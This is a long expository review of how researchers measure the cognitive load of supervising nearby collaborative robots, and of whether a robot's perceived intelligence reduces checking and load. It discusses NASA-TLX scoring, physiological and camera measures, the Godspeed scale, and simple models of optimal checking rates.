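# Cognitive load in supervising nearby robots, and whether a robot's perceived intelligence reduces it

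## What supervising a nearby robot involves, and the claim to be tested

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that can work near people without a safety fence. The people beside it usually have their own job to do while they watch the robot and step in when it goes wrong. Watching takes mental effort, but it might take less when the robot seems intelligent, just as people check on a colleague less once they think the colleague knows the work. Whether this happens with robots, and what workers fail to notice if it does, are empirical questions.

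Take a worker who assembles small water pumps. On the same bench a robot arm picks housings and rubber seals out of bins and sets them in a fixture, a shaped holder, in the order in which the worker will need them. The worker, meanwhile, is driving screws into the previous pump. This person has to keep track of:

- where the arm will move next, and whether a hand is about to be in its way;
- whether the arm's work is right (the correct part, the right way up, fully seated);
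- when to step in, since a seal that sits slightly askew may settle by itself or may jam the next three pumps;
- their own pump, and which screw comes next.

Watching the arm, inspecting its parts and driving a screw are not hard individually, but a person has to look at each one and can only look in one place at a time.

Supervising means watching a robot that acts on its own, judging whether it is working correctly, and stepping in when it is not. *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2020) separates the supervisor, who monitors the robot and gives it instructions, from four other roles: the operator, who controls it directly; the collaborator, who depends on its actions from moment to moment; the cooperator, who shares its overall goal but has a separate task; and the bystander, who only shares its space. The pump assembler is a cooperator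 by job description, a supervisor when checking a seal, and a bystander when the arm swings past their wrist. To avoid a collision, even a bystander needs a mental picture of what the robot will do, as Onnasch and Roesler point out. So it is not obvious how much of the assembler's tiredness at the end of a shift comes from supervising.

### What changes when the robot is in the room

In many experiments, people supervise a robot from a screen. In *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), for instance, participants played a resource game with a small robot they could see only on a live video feed. The researchers had space missions in mind, so messages to and from the robot took up to ten seconds to arrive. At the pump bench there is no such delay, and the worker isn't limited to a camera's view and can lean over to look behind the gripper.

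Working beside the robot at a bench first adds the risk of being hit by it. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, lists collisions after unexpected movements or sensor failures, and hands getting caught between the arm and a fixed object. Safety functions reduce some of this risk. Some cobots stop when a person comes too close, and others limit their force and stop on contact. These functions protect the worker but don't detect assembly errors, such as a seal set into the pump upside down. Because force-limiting robots usually need contact before they stop, EU-OSHA also asks that their movements be logical and predictable to the person nearby, which assumes that the person is still following them.

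A worker at a bench also has a manual task to do while supervising the robot. People at screens can have second tasks too, but driving a screw occupies both the hands and the eyes. Purely mental tasks can also hurt performance. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Billing, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Pluchino and colleagues in which older workers did a manufacturing task with a cobot. They made more errors and took longer when they also had to do mathematics.

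Seeing the robot move in person also matters for how people trust and perceive it. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants worked with robot teammates in either a real room or a virtual version of it. In the real room, they based their trust on the robots' physical presence and on what they saw the robots do. One participant mostly trusted them because "they're in the room, physically". In the virtual version, trust depended on how reliable the alerts were, and physical effort was lower but mental demand was higher. Participants in the real room also tended to describe the robots as limited tools, while the virtual robots came across more as assistants or teammates. These findings are themes from interviews, not load scores, and a simulated room differs from a camera feed. They are still a reason to be careful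 with studies in which people judge a robot's intelligence from a video, because that impression may not hold when people work beside the robot.

### Forms of shared work, and how common they are

EU-OSHA uses three terms for how closely people and robots work together. In coexistence, they share a workspace but not a task. In cooperation, they share a goal but have separate tasks. In collaboration, they also divide the subtasks between them in time and space, as when they lift and position a heavy object together. The pump bench is cooperation, and the agency's own example is nearly the same job, a pick-and-place robot that prepares parts for an assembly worker. Fraunhofer IKS's *Human-robot collaboration* defines the first two terms differently. There, coexistence means that person and machine work without a fence but in separate areas, and cooperation means that they use the same area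 at different times.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, put the number of factory robots worldwide, fenced and unfenced, at 5 million in 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Cobots are a small part of that. Nearly 58,000 shipped in 2025, up 14.5% in a year, according to Interact Analysis' *Collaborative robots shipments will more than double by 2030* (2026), and moving materials and assembling products brought in almost half of cobot revenue. In a 2024 European survey that EU-OSHA cites, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace.

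According to the IFR, whose view EU-OSHA repeats, people and cobots still mostly work side by side, either on separate tasks or one after the other. Many of these workers may have little supervising to do and may mainly need to stay out of the robot's way.

### Load, awareness and trust

Cognitive load, also called mental workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. *The Impacts of Human-Cobot Collaboration on Perceived Cognitive Load and Usability* (2023) borrows a similar definition, the cognitive resources that a person uses for a task at a given time. The timing matters because the load of supervision varies from close to nothing while the arm repeats a familiar move to a great deal in the two seconds when a seal looks wrong.

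Load is also different from the amount of work. A robot arm that does half of the assembly leaves the worker with fewer parts to handle but one more thing to watch, and researchers have started from opposite guesses about the net effect. *The Impacts of Human-Cobot Collaboration on Perceived Cognitive Load and Usability* hypothesized that people would feel less load when they assembled with a cobot, despite the extra coordination. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Pick the Right Co-Worker*, were concerned that assembly with a robot may increase cognitive demand. Both could be right for different workstations, which is one reason researchers measure load with questionnaires and sensors.

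Situation awareness is noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For the pump assembler, that means seeing that the seal is askew, realising that the pump will leak, and expecting the next housing to jam on top of it. Awareness and low load are both desirable, but they conflict because the easiest way to reduce the load is to stop looking. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, proposed performative autonomy, a design meant to avoid this conflict, in which a robot acts less autonomous than it is. The robot asks its human teammate questions that it does not need answered, so that the person keeps up with the task, ideally without being much busier.

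Trust is the attitude that a robot will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Over-trust is more trust than the robot's competence warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less often, or less attentively, than its actual failure rate calls for. Over-trust is a belief and complacency is a behavior, so either can occur without the other. A worker who over-trusts the arm may still inspect every seal because the rules require it, and a worker who thinks poorly of the arm may skip inspections because the line is running late. EU-OSHA links too little trust to anxiety and distraction, for example after false alarms, and too much trust to over-reliance, reduced vigilance and more accidents.

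### Seeming intelligent and being competent

Perceived intelligence is how competent, knowledgeable and sensible people judge a robot to be, regardless of what it can do. Actual competence is how well the robot performs. Reliability, or how often the robot does its job without failing, is the part of competence that matters most to a supervisor. Perceived autonomy is how far people believe the robot acts without human help.

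Suppose the pump bench gets a new arm. Its screen shows a face that turns toward each part, and its voice announces which seal comes next and asks the worker to confirm. The old arm silently repeated one taught motion without help. The new arm will probably seem more intelligent. Onnasch and Roesler note that human likeness could raise expectations about a robot's competence, knowledge and autonomy. But suppose the old arm misplaced one part in 10,000 and the new one, which has a worse gripper, misplaces one in 50. Then the robot that seems more intelligent is less reliable, and its questions may also make it seem less autonomous.

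There is evidence that a robot seems less autonomous when it asks questions. Sousa Silva and colleagues had 76 people play three rounds of a resource game with a robot whose abilities stayed the same throughout. In one round the robot asked which of three resources it should collect next, in another it chose one and asked for a yes or no, and in another it announced its choice. Its average autonomy ratings were 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9 respectively on a seven-point scale. Participants thought the robot was less able to plan, act and operate without outside control when it asked questions, but no worse at sensing its surroundings.

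The differences are modest, and the participants were not exactly fooled, since a robot that waits for an answer does leave the decision to the person. But they could not see that the robot did not need to do so. The ratings also concern autonomy rather than intelligence, although Sousa Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which less autonomous robots may have seemed less intelligent to people.

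### The claim

The idea that a robot's perceived intelligence makes it less tiring to supervise is really a chain of four links:

1. The robot seems intelligent to the worker.
2. The worker therefore expects it to fail less often.
3. Expecting fewer failures, the worker checks it less.
4. Because checking takes attention, the worker's cognitive load falls.

Each link can fail. A face and a voice may not make the arm seem more intelligent to somebody who has worked beside it for six months. A worker may find a robot intelligent and still expect trouble from it, because an arm that plans a new path each time looks smarter than one that repeats a taught motion but is harder to predict. Somebody who expects no misplaced seals may still watch the arm to protect their wrist. And a worker who spends less attention on checking may need that attention to keep up with a faster line. EU-OSHA lists higher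 productivity demands among the ways cobots can increase workload.

Load has to be measured separately from checking, although it is especially easy to assume that less checking means less load. Billing and colleagues describe an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which people who looked for defects with a robot partner found fewer of them, on average, than people who worked alone. Their editorial suggests in one passage that the people with a partner may have spent more mental energy, but in another it treats the missed defects as a sign that their load was lower. The missed defects show that the checking got worse, but they don't show whether the load changed.

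Load may also affect trust, so a study in which the two move together does not confirm the chain. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people trusted a robot that stacked a pyramid more under high load than under low load, as measured by a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum. They also rated the robot as more competent under high load than they had at the start. In *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), which used a pair-matching game with either a humanoid robot or a plainly mechanical one, trust fell as load rose. Perhaps overloaded people rely on the robot when it is doing the work and resent it when it is part of the pressure, but the tasks are so different that it is hard to tell.

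Even if every link holds, the reduced load is safe only if the worker's expectation is correct. Suppose the arm places 1,000 parts a day and the worker, who trusts it, inspects every tenth one. The old arm misplaces about one part every ten days, and the inspections miss nine out of ten of those. The new arm misplaces 20 parts a day. With the same inspection effort, the worker catches two of them and the other 18 go into pumps. Only experiments with failing robots can show whether catching two a day is enough to change anybody's mind about an arm that seems clever.

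## How cognitive load and perceived intelligence are measured

To find out whether an intelligent-seeming arm makes the pump assembler's work less tiring, a researcher has to measure each step in that process separately. Cognitive load is the hardest to observe because nobody can see how much of a person's attention is in use. Researchers estimate it by asking people about it, watching how they cope with extra work, or recording signals from their bodies.

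### The NASA-TLX

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which came out of aviation research in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulations, in which people had rated ten possible contributors to workload. They settled on six scales, which people rate from 0 to 100 after a task:

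- mental demand, or how much thinking and perceiving the task took;
- physical demand;
- temporal demand, or how much time pressure they felt;
- performance, or how well they think they did, where 0 is good and 100 is poor;
- effort, or how hard they had to work, mentally and physically;
- frustration, which includes stress, irritation and insecurity.

In the original version, people also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, so the weights always add up to 15. Suppose the pump assembler gives these answers at the end of a shift:

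| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 275 | 15 | 860 |

Dividing 860 by 15 gives a weighted score of 57.3. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, called the Raw TLX. Here it is 275 / 6 = 45.8. The weighted score is higher because this worker gave the highest ratings to the scales that mattered most to them.

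The choice of score can also determine whether a study finds that a robot reduced or increased workload. Suppose the bench gets a new arm that is easier to follow but further away, so the worker has to reach for each part. Mental demand falls from 70 to 55 and physical demand rises from 20 to 40. Physical demand has a weight of 0, so the weighted score drops from 57.3 to 52.3, but the plain average rises from 45.8 to 46.7.

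Researchers disagree about whether the weighted score or the plain average is better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, counted 29 comparisons, in which the plain average was more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". She explains that the weights were included because people mean different things by workload. But the pairwise comparisons used to set the weights capture those differences crudely. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out that the comparisons don't allow ties, so anybody who answers consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a worker finds five of the scales equally important and one slightly less so, that one drops out of the score completely. They recommend other ways of setting weights, and accept the plain average only when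 the six scales are known to matter about equally. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, call the weighting obsolete and favour the plain average.

For cobots, the physical scale is the main difficulty. An arm that carries the pump housings lowers physical demand, and with it the plain average, even if supervising the arm is no easier than before. Reporting all six ratings as well as the total therefore helps, but researchers often don't even make clear which total they used. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes skipping the weights as the most common change to the procedure. Yet when Babaei and colleagues sampled 75 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, they found that researchers stated they had used the plain average in only 14 and weights in two.

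The questionnaire itself is also open to doubt. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, rates it at 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. Babaei and colleagues tested whether it detects a known difference in difficulty. Their 98 participants typed sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn, either every second or every half-second. People needed about twice as many steps per character with the faster version (11.8 against 5.6), but their average workload scores did not differ significantly (48 with the faster version, 52 with the slower).

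This is weaker evidence against the NASA-TLX than it seems. Each step in the faster version took half as long, so both groups needed just under six seconds per character. Each participant also tried only one speed, so nobody had an easier or harder version to compare it with. As Hart notes, people give such ratings relative to whatever else they have just experienced. Scores should be more sensitive when the same people work with both robots than when the experiment compares two groups.

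### Side tasks

Researchers can measure how much attention it takes to supervise a robot arm by adding a small side task and recording how well people do it. As long as people put supervision first, worse performance on the side task means they have less attention to spare.

Zakeri, Arif and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Assessment of Cognitive Workload Using Neural, Subjective and Behavioural Measures*, tried this with people working beside a cobot. The robot handed them boxes, each printed with an equation and the name of a colour in ink of a different colour. Participants had to sort the box by the ink colour if the equation was correct, and by the word if it wasn't. The robot didn't wait for people who fell behind. In half of the conditions, a beep also sounded every half-second to a second, and participants had to respond to each one with a foot pedal.

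People reported more load when they had to respond to the beeps. But the number of beeps they missed didn't differ significantly between conditions, or between those conditions and a session in which they only pressed the pedal. Their reactions were a better guide to load, differing significantly from the pedal-only session in two of the four conditions with beeps. In the last of these conditions, when robot speed, payload and complexity were all high, most people missed relatively few beeps. Zakeri and colleagues suggest that they had become practised, or had shifted their attention from the boxes to the beeps. If they had shifted their attention, missing few beeps would have been a false sign of spare capacity.

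People reported more load with two tasks than with one, which is expected because the experiment also used the beeps to make the work harder. A study of supervision would have to keep the side task the same while changing the robot.

The type of side task matters too. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, people have separate pools of attention, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. Supervising a robot arm is mostly visual, so a worker might answer every beep while having no visual attention to spare. A visual side task would be more sensitive, but it would take the worker's eyes off the robot and change the behavior the researcher wants to observe.

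### Bodily signals

Signals from the body can track cognitive load from moment to moment without disturbing the task, whereas questionnaires are answered after it and side tasks interfere with it. But most of these signals also respond to things other than cognitive load that happen constantly at a workbench.

| Signal | What it picks up | What else changes it beside a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | Differences in the time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink with mental effort | Lifting, walking, changes of posture, talking |
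| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, which rises with stress and arousal | Heat, physical work, a fright when the arm comes close |
| Pupil size | Widening with mental effort and arousal | Looking from a bright screen into a dark parts bin |
| Eye movements | Where a person looks, for how long, and how often the gaze jumps | The layout of the bench and the steps of the manual task |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Electrical activity of the brain, in which some rhythms weaken and others strengthen as tasks get harder | Blinks, tension in the jaw and neck, electrodes that shift |
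| fNIRS (infrared light through the scalp) | Changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain | Head movements, jaw muscles, blood flow in the scalp |

Researchers usually compare these signals with a resting baseline. In *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies*, Testa, Simeone and colleagues (2025) scale each person's heart, eye and skin data by values recorded at rest, and cite evidence that a calming video gives a steadier baseline than an easy game. They also record temperature, humidity and noise. A resting baseline removes differences between people, but not the effect of physical work such as driving screws. For the pump bench, a better comparison would be the same assembly work with the arm switched off.

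Movement also makes some recordings unusable. Zakeri and colleagues recorded EEG and fNIRS from 13 people and had to discard four of them because of poor signal quality, even though the participants mostly stood at one workstation and sorted boxes. They used several filters to remove artefacts from the other nine. The best combination of brain signals accounted for about 65% of the variation in missed beeps, but the best combinations for questionnaire scores and reaction times accounted for less. Some of that fit is probably luck, because there were many combinations to choose from and only nine people.

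Even a clean signal rarely reflects thinking alone. Skin conductance rises when somebody is struggling to judge a seal and also when they are afraid of being hit. That fear hardly arises at a screen, but it might account for most of the change next to a moving arm. A robot that seems intelligent could then lower skin conductance by making people less nervous, without being any easier to supervise.

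### Estimating load with a camera

Sensors on the body are also impractical on a factory floor, so some researchers estimate load from video. A camera tracks the person's head, upper body and hands, and software converts their movements into a load score. One aim is to let a robot adapt to the person's load as they work.

In the 2022 experiment by Lagomarsino and colleagues, 14 people assembled aluminium profiles while a helper, either a person or a robot arm, handed them parts. Software recorded how much of the time they looked away from the work, how often they went back to earlier instructions, and how often and how long they looked at the helper. A weighted sum of such factors gave a score for mental effort. This score correlated positively with a measure from heart-rate variability in 13 of the 14 people, significantly in seven. A separate stress score, which counted how often people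 moved restlessly and touched their own bodies, correlated positively with skin conductance in 13 people, significantly in five.

Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload*, built a newer system specifically for assembly with a robot. It divides the bench into areas for assembly, storage, instructions and the robot, and works out which one the person is attending to, mainly from the direction of their head. The score has five parts:

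- the share of time spent on assembly;
- the share spent on finding parts;
- the share spent on reading instructions;
- how often attention switches between areas, with some switches counting more than others;
- how long the hands stay nearly still while the robot is involved and the step is unfinished, which the system treats as hesitation.

Ten students and other members of a university built a gearbox at three levels of difficulty. Their average rating of perceived load (Raw TLX) rose with difficulty, from 6.75 to 7.26 to 8.45 on the study's scale. Within each level, the researchers compared the camera score with heart signals and found a significant relationship in seven of the nine people with complete data. They don't report the direction or size of the relationship, so the score could have risen with a heart measure in one person and fallen with it in another. Xiong and colleagues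 call the score a behavioral proxy, not a direct measure of workload, which seems right.

Neither scoring system can settle whether checking a robot less reduces cognitive load. Lagomarsino and colleagues count looking at the robot arm as part of mental effort, so a worker who stops checking it scores lower by definition, whether or not they are using less attention overall. Xiong and colleagues leave the time spent watching the robot out of their total. Three of their five parts are shares of the whole observation time, so a worker who watches the robot for longer has smaller shares left for other activities and scores lower on those parts. More checking might therefore look like lower load.

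### Three types of load

A single score also doesn't show where load comes from. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed to improve teaching, divides it into three types. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from distractions and the way information is presented. Germane load is the effort of learning, such as building a mental picture of how something works. At the pump bench, judging whether a seal sits properly is intrinsic, straining to see it behind the gripper is extraneous, and working out which parts the arm tends to misplace is germane.

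*Identifying the Contributors of Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Load in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kalatzis, Girishan Prabhu and Stanley, 2025) tried to separate the types of load through interviews. Twelve students used a joystick to make a cobot pick up objects and drop them in a bin. They did this in two sessions, one of which added a visual detection task. Afterwards the researchers asked, for example, whether they had to stop and think during parts of the task, whether anything around them was distracting, and what skills they had picked up.

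More than 80% of participants said they had slowed down or stopped in the harder session, and 70% in the easier one, mainly because of the robot's speed and the need to do several things at once. The researchers classed this as intrinsic load. All twelve described a learning curve. When the arm moved slowly, some let their attention wander, and one said it was "slow enough I could look at other stuff". The researchers classed this as extraneous load.

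The types of load are hard to tell apart in the participants' answers. Several participants complained about the position of the joystick buttons, which the study lists under intrinsic load, although button placement is not part of the difficulty of picking up a block. Someone who looks around because the robot is slow may have too little to do rather than too much. The participants also steered the robot themselves, so they were operators rather than supervisors.

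The three types are still useful for thinking about the claim that perceived intelligence reduces load. A robot could reduce extraneous load by making its state easier to see, or intrinsic load by failing in fewer ways. A worker who checks the robot less because it seems intelligent is doing less of the task, but neither type of load has changed.

Babaei and colleagues object to using "cognitive load" to mean mental workload, because "cognitive load" comes from research on learning and "mental workload" from research on pilots and other operators. Studies of human-robot interaction mostly ignore the distinction and use the NASA-TLX for both.

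### Perceived intelligence and perceived autonomy

The usual measure of how intelligent a robot seems is one part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of five rating scales from 2009 that also covers how humanlike, lifelike, likeable and safe a robot seems. For perceived intelligence, people place the robot on a five-point scale between each of these pairs of words:

- incompetent and competent;
- ignorant and knowledgeable;
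- irresponsible and responsible;
- unintelligent and intelligent;
- foolish and sensible.

The score is the average of the five answers and takes less than a minute to collect, but it combines judgments that a supervisor has good reason to keep separate. For example, a worker at the pump bench might give the talking arm, which fails more often, a 2 for competence, 4 for knowledge, 3 for responsibility, 5 for intelligence and 3 for sense. The same worker might give the silent arm, which almost never fails, 5, 2, 4, 2 and 4. Both arms average 3.4, although the worker thinks the talking arm is clever and unreliable and the silent arm is simple and dependable.

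The scale also overlaps with the rest of the questionnaire, since people who like a robot tend to rate it as more intelligent. A friendly face can therefore raise the score without changing what people think the robot can do. The positive word is always on the same side, so respondents can easily tick the same column throughout. None of the items is about a particular task or failure rate. To test the link between perceived intelligence and expected failures, researchers have to ask about failures directly, for example how many of the next 100 parts a worker expects the arm to misplace.

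Researchers long had no proper scale for perceived autonomy, and an earlier study relied on a single question about how autonomous the system seemed. Sousa Silva and colleagues developed the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale in the experiment with the resource-collecting robot. People rate its 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale has three statements for each of five abilities: sensing, planning, acting, pursuing goals, and operating without outside control. One statement about control is "The robot makes its own choices."

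The answers were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. This statistic approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also agree with the others. A high value is good for a scale that measures one thing, but less reassuring for one meant to separate five, because people may be giving their overall impression 15 times. The robot's questions lowered only some of the five ratings, which is some evidence that people did distinguish between them. The researchers had not expected the ratings for pursuing goals to stay the same, and they suspect that those three statements need work. They describe the validation as preliminary. Experts have yet to review the statements, and nobody has tested whether the answers fall into five groups.

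### Why the measures diverge, and how to measure checking

When researchers use several measures of load, the results often conflict. In the experiment by Lagomarsino and colleagues, participants reported slightly less load with a robot that moved only when they authorised it than with a human helper (median NASA-TLX scores of 52.5 and 56.7), but their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was higher with the robot. Results from two questionnaires can also differ. In the study by Babaei and colleagues, scores on a questionnaire about the use of particular mental resources correlated only weakly with NASA-TLX scores (0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

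The measures may disagree because they cover different periods. A skin sensor registers a worker's response during the two seconds in which a seal looks wrong, while a questionnaire at the end of the shift covers eight hours, and it is unclear how much people base their rating on the worst moment, the average or the total. People may also compensate as the work gets harder, either by trying harder to maintain their performance or by lowering their standards, so that their effort stays the same but their work gets worse. In one inspection experiment, reported effort and the detection of defects disagreed, so it matters which of these happened.

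Boredom also complicates workload ratings. Hart notes that people can rate a monitoring task as very demanding even though it seems to require almost nothing of them, and Babaei and colleagues mention two samples of people who scored 12 and 15 out of 100 when they only had to wait. A worker who watches a nearly perfect robot arm all day may therefore report a high load without doing much checking. Some researchers conclude that these measures don't all reflect a single quantity called workload, and that each score should be interpreted only as a result on its own measure. At the least, researchers who report lower load should name the measure they used.

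Measures of load can't replace a measure of checking, so researchers have to measure checking directly, by counting glances at the robot, parts picked up for inspection, or interventions, or by timing how long a person looks at the robot. Xiong and colleagues also compute the share of time a person's head is turned to one area while their hands work in another, as when a worker watches the robot arm while driving a screw. They leave this out of their workload score, but it comes close to describing what a supervisor at a bench does.

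Glances are an imperfect measure of how well a worker checks a robot's work. A camera that tracks the head misses quick looks made with the eyes alone. A worker may also watch the robot arm's elbow to avoid being hit and never look at the seal. A worker could spot a mistake only by looking at the fixture after the arm releases a part and before the next part covers it. Even then, a person can look straight at a crooked seal without noticing it, so researchers also need to plant some errors and count how many of them workers catch.

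A glance is also not a direct sign of distrust. Lagomarsino and colleagues compared how much people looked at their helper with how much they said they trusted it, and found the expected relationship in nine of 14 people. But each person contributed only three sessions, and about half of the correlations would go in the expected direction by chance.

A NASA-TLX score from the pump bench is much easier to interpret when the worker's glances at the fixture and error detection are measured separately. If the score falls while the worker looks at the fixture as often as before and catches as many misplaced seals, supervising the arm has become easier. If the score falls but the worker looks less often and misplaced seals go into pumps, the worker has stopped doing part of the job. If the worker looks less often but the score stays the same, the worker is probably paying attention to something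 else.

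## What theory predicts about monitoring a robot that seems competent

When a worker checks a robot less because it seems competent, they save attention but risk missing errors. A simple model can show how the saving compares with the risk. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it assumes the worker weighs the two more exactly than any real worker does.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose the pump assembler checks the robot arm r times a minute, at even intervals, and each check takes c minutes of attention. The arm makes e errors a minute, at unpredictable moments, and each error lasts until the assembler notices it. For example, the gripper might slip out of line and leave every later seal askew. Each minute an error goes unnoticed adds L minutes of rework.

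An error can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half an interval, or 1/(2r) minutes. The total cost per minute of work is therefore:

rc + eL/(2r)

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its slope, c − eL/(2r²), is zero:

r = √(eL/(2c))

Suppose a check takes three seconds (c = 0.05), the arm makes one error an hour (e = 1/60), and each minute an error goes unnoticed adds six minutes of rework (L = 6). The best rate is then one check a minute, at which checking and rework together take six seconds of every minute (0.10). If the arm seems more or less competent than it is, the worker misjudges e, but the real error rate stays the same.

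| Errors the worker expects | Errors the arm makes | Checks per minute | Cost of checking | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | One an hour | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One every 4 hours | One an hour | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| One every 100 hours | One an hour | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| One every 4 hours | One every 4 hours | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
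| Four an hour | One an hour | 2 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

A worker who expects the arm to make an error every four hours checks it every two minutes instead of every minute. This saves 1.5 seconds of attention per minute, whether or not the expectation is right. If it is right, the total loss is 0.05. If the arm actually fails every hour, the total is 0.125, which is more than if the worker had kept checking every minute.

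Stopping checks altogether would also save a worker only three seconds a minute, while the harm from errors would keep growing. Because the predicted rate of checking varies with the square root of the error rate the worker expects, they would halve their checks only if they believed errors were four times rarer. An arm that seems slightly more reliable should therefore make little difference to how often they check.

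A robot's apparent competence helps most when the worker starts out expecting too many errors. A worker who expects four errors an hour checks every 30 seconds, and most of their burden is the attention this takes. If the arm's behavior convinced them that it fails only once an hour, they would check half as often and be better off.

Workers can also learn from the errors they find. Somebody who expects one error every 100 hours, or about one every twelve shifts, would find roughly eight in a single shift and should soon raise their estimate. But this works only because errors in the model last until somebody notices them, and a worker may never find out about a crooked seal once it is inside a pump.

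Reliability engineers use the same formula for equipment whose failures stay hidden until somebody tests it, such as standby generators and stored missiles. *Inspection Policies*, a review of these models, derives the formula and shows that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock. When a machine fails more often as it ages, the checks should get closer together. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown. A worker with a new robot arm doesn't know its probability of failure, and if they followed such a schedule, how clever the arm seemed wouldn't affect how often they checked it.

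### How people decide when to look

In the 1960s the engineer John Senders proposed that people look at an instrument in proportion to its bandwidth, which is roughly how fast its reading fluctuates. Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, an observer must sample a signal at least twice as often as its fastest fluctuation to reconstruct it. When researchers had people watch dials, they found that people don't follow Senders's formula exactly.

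Senders tested this on very few people, so Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the work with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched videos of six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. As in Senders's data, they looked more often at faster dials, but they looked at the slow dials more than the theorem requires and at the fast ones less. By the last video, the fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest but got only about two and a half times as many glances.

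In Sheridan and Rouse's *Supervisory sampling and control* (1972), participants predicted a fluctuating signal and were penalized each time they sampled it. They similarly tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when long intervals were optimal. If workers monitor robots the same way, believing that the arm rarely fails will reduce their checking by less than the square-root formula predicts. But neither experiment involved a machine that people could come to trust.

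People also look more often at some moments than at others. In the dial experiment, they were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. A pump assembler could similarly look up whenever the arm presses a seal into place, and catch more errors with fewer glances. The assembler's general opinion of the arm would then matter less than what the arm is doing at that moment.

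Eisma and colleagues also describe a model by Carbonell in which instruments compete for an operator's attention. The risk of ignoring an instrument depends on how likely it is to go out of bounds and how serious that would be, and it grows with the time since the operator last looked. At the pump bench, the half-driven screw and the arm compete for the worker's attention. A worker might therefore check the arm less because the screw is difficult, even if they trust the arm no more than before.

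A newer model, SEEV, predicts where people look from four factors: salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes or head must move), expectancy (how often something is likely to happen there) and value (how much it matters). Perceived intelligence mainly changes expectancy, but effort had a large effect in the dial experiment. The glance rate rose more than twice as steeply with bandwidth when the fast dials were in the middle of the display as when they were at the edges. Moving the fixture closer to the pump might therefore change how often the worker checks it, even if their opinion of the arm stays the same.

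These models also make it harder to decide when less checking counts as complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the pump model, this strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, presumably because the costs were set up differently. People with constantly reliable automation used a more costly strategy, but it improved over time, which is inconsistent with complacency according to the study.

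*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, is less optimistic, concluding that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Both could be right, since people can improve and still check less than they should. But researchers need some estimate of the right amount of checking before they can call a worker complacent.

### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

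In the checking model, the arm is either working properly or failing. Many robots get worse gradually when nobody attends to them, for example as they drift off course. Neglect tolerance is how long a person can leave a robot unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine this time (NT) with the effort of each intervention (IE), which is roughly the minutes it takes to get the robot going again. The share of a person's time that the robot demands is:

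IE/(IE + NT)

The inverse, (IE + NT)/IE, is called fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle.

Suppose an arm runs acceptably for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. It takes 2/8, or 25%, of the worker's time, so the fan-out is four. While one robot runs on its own, the person has time for three two-minute interventions with other robots, which is how Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the result in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*.

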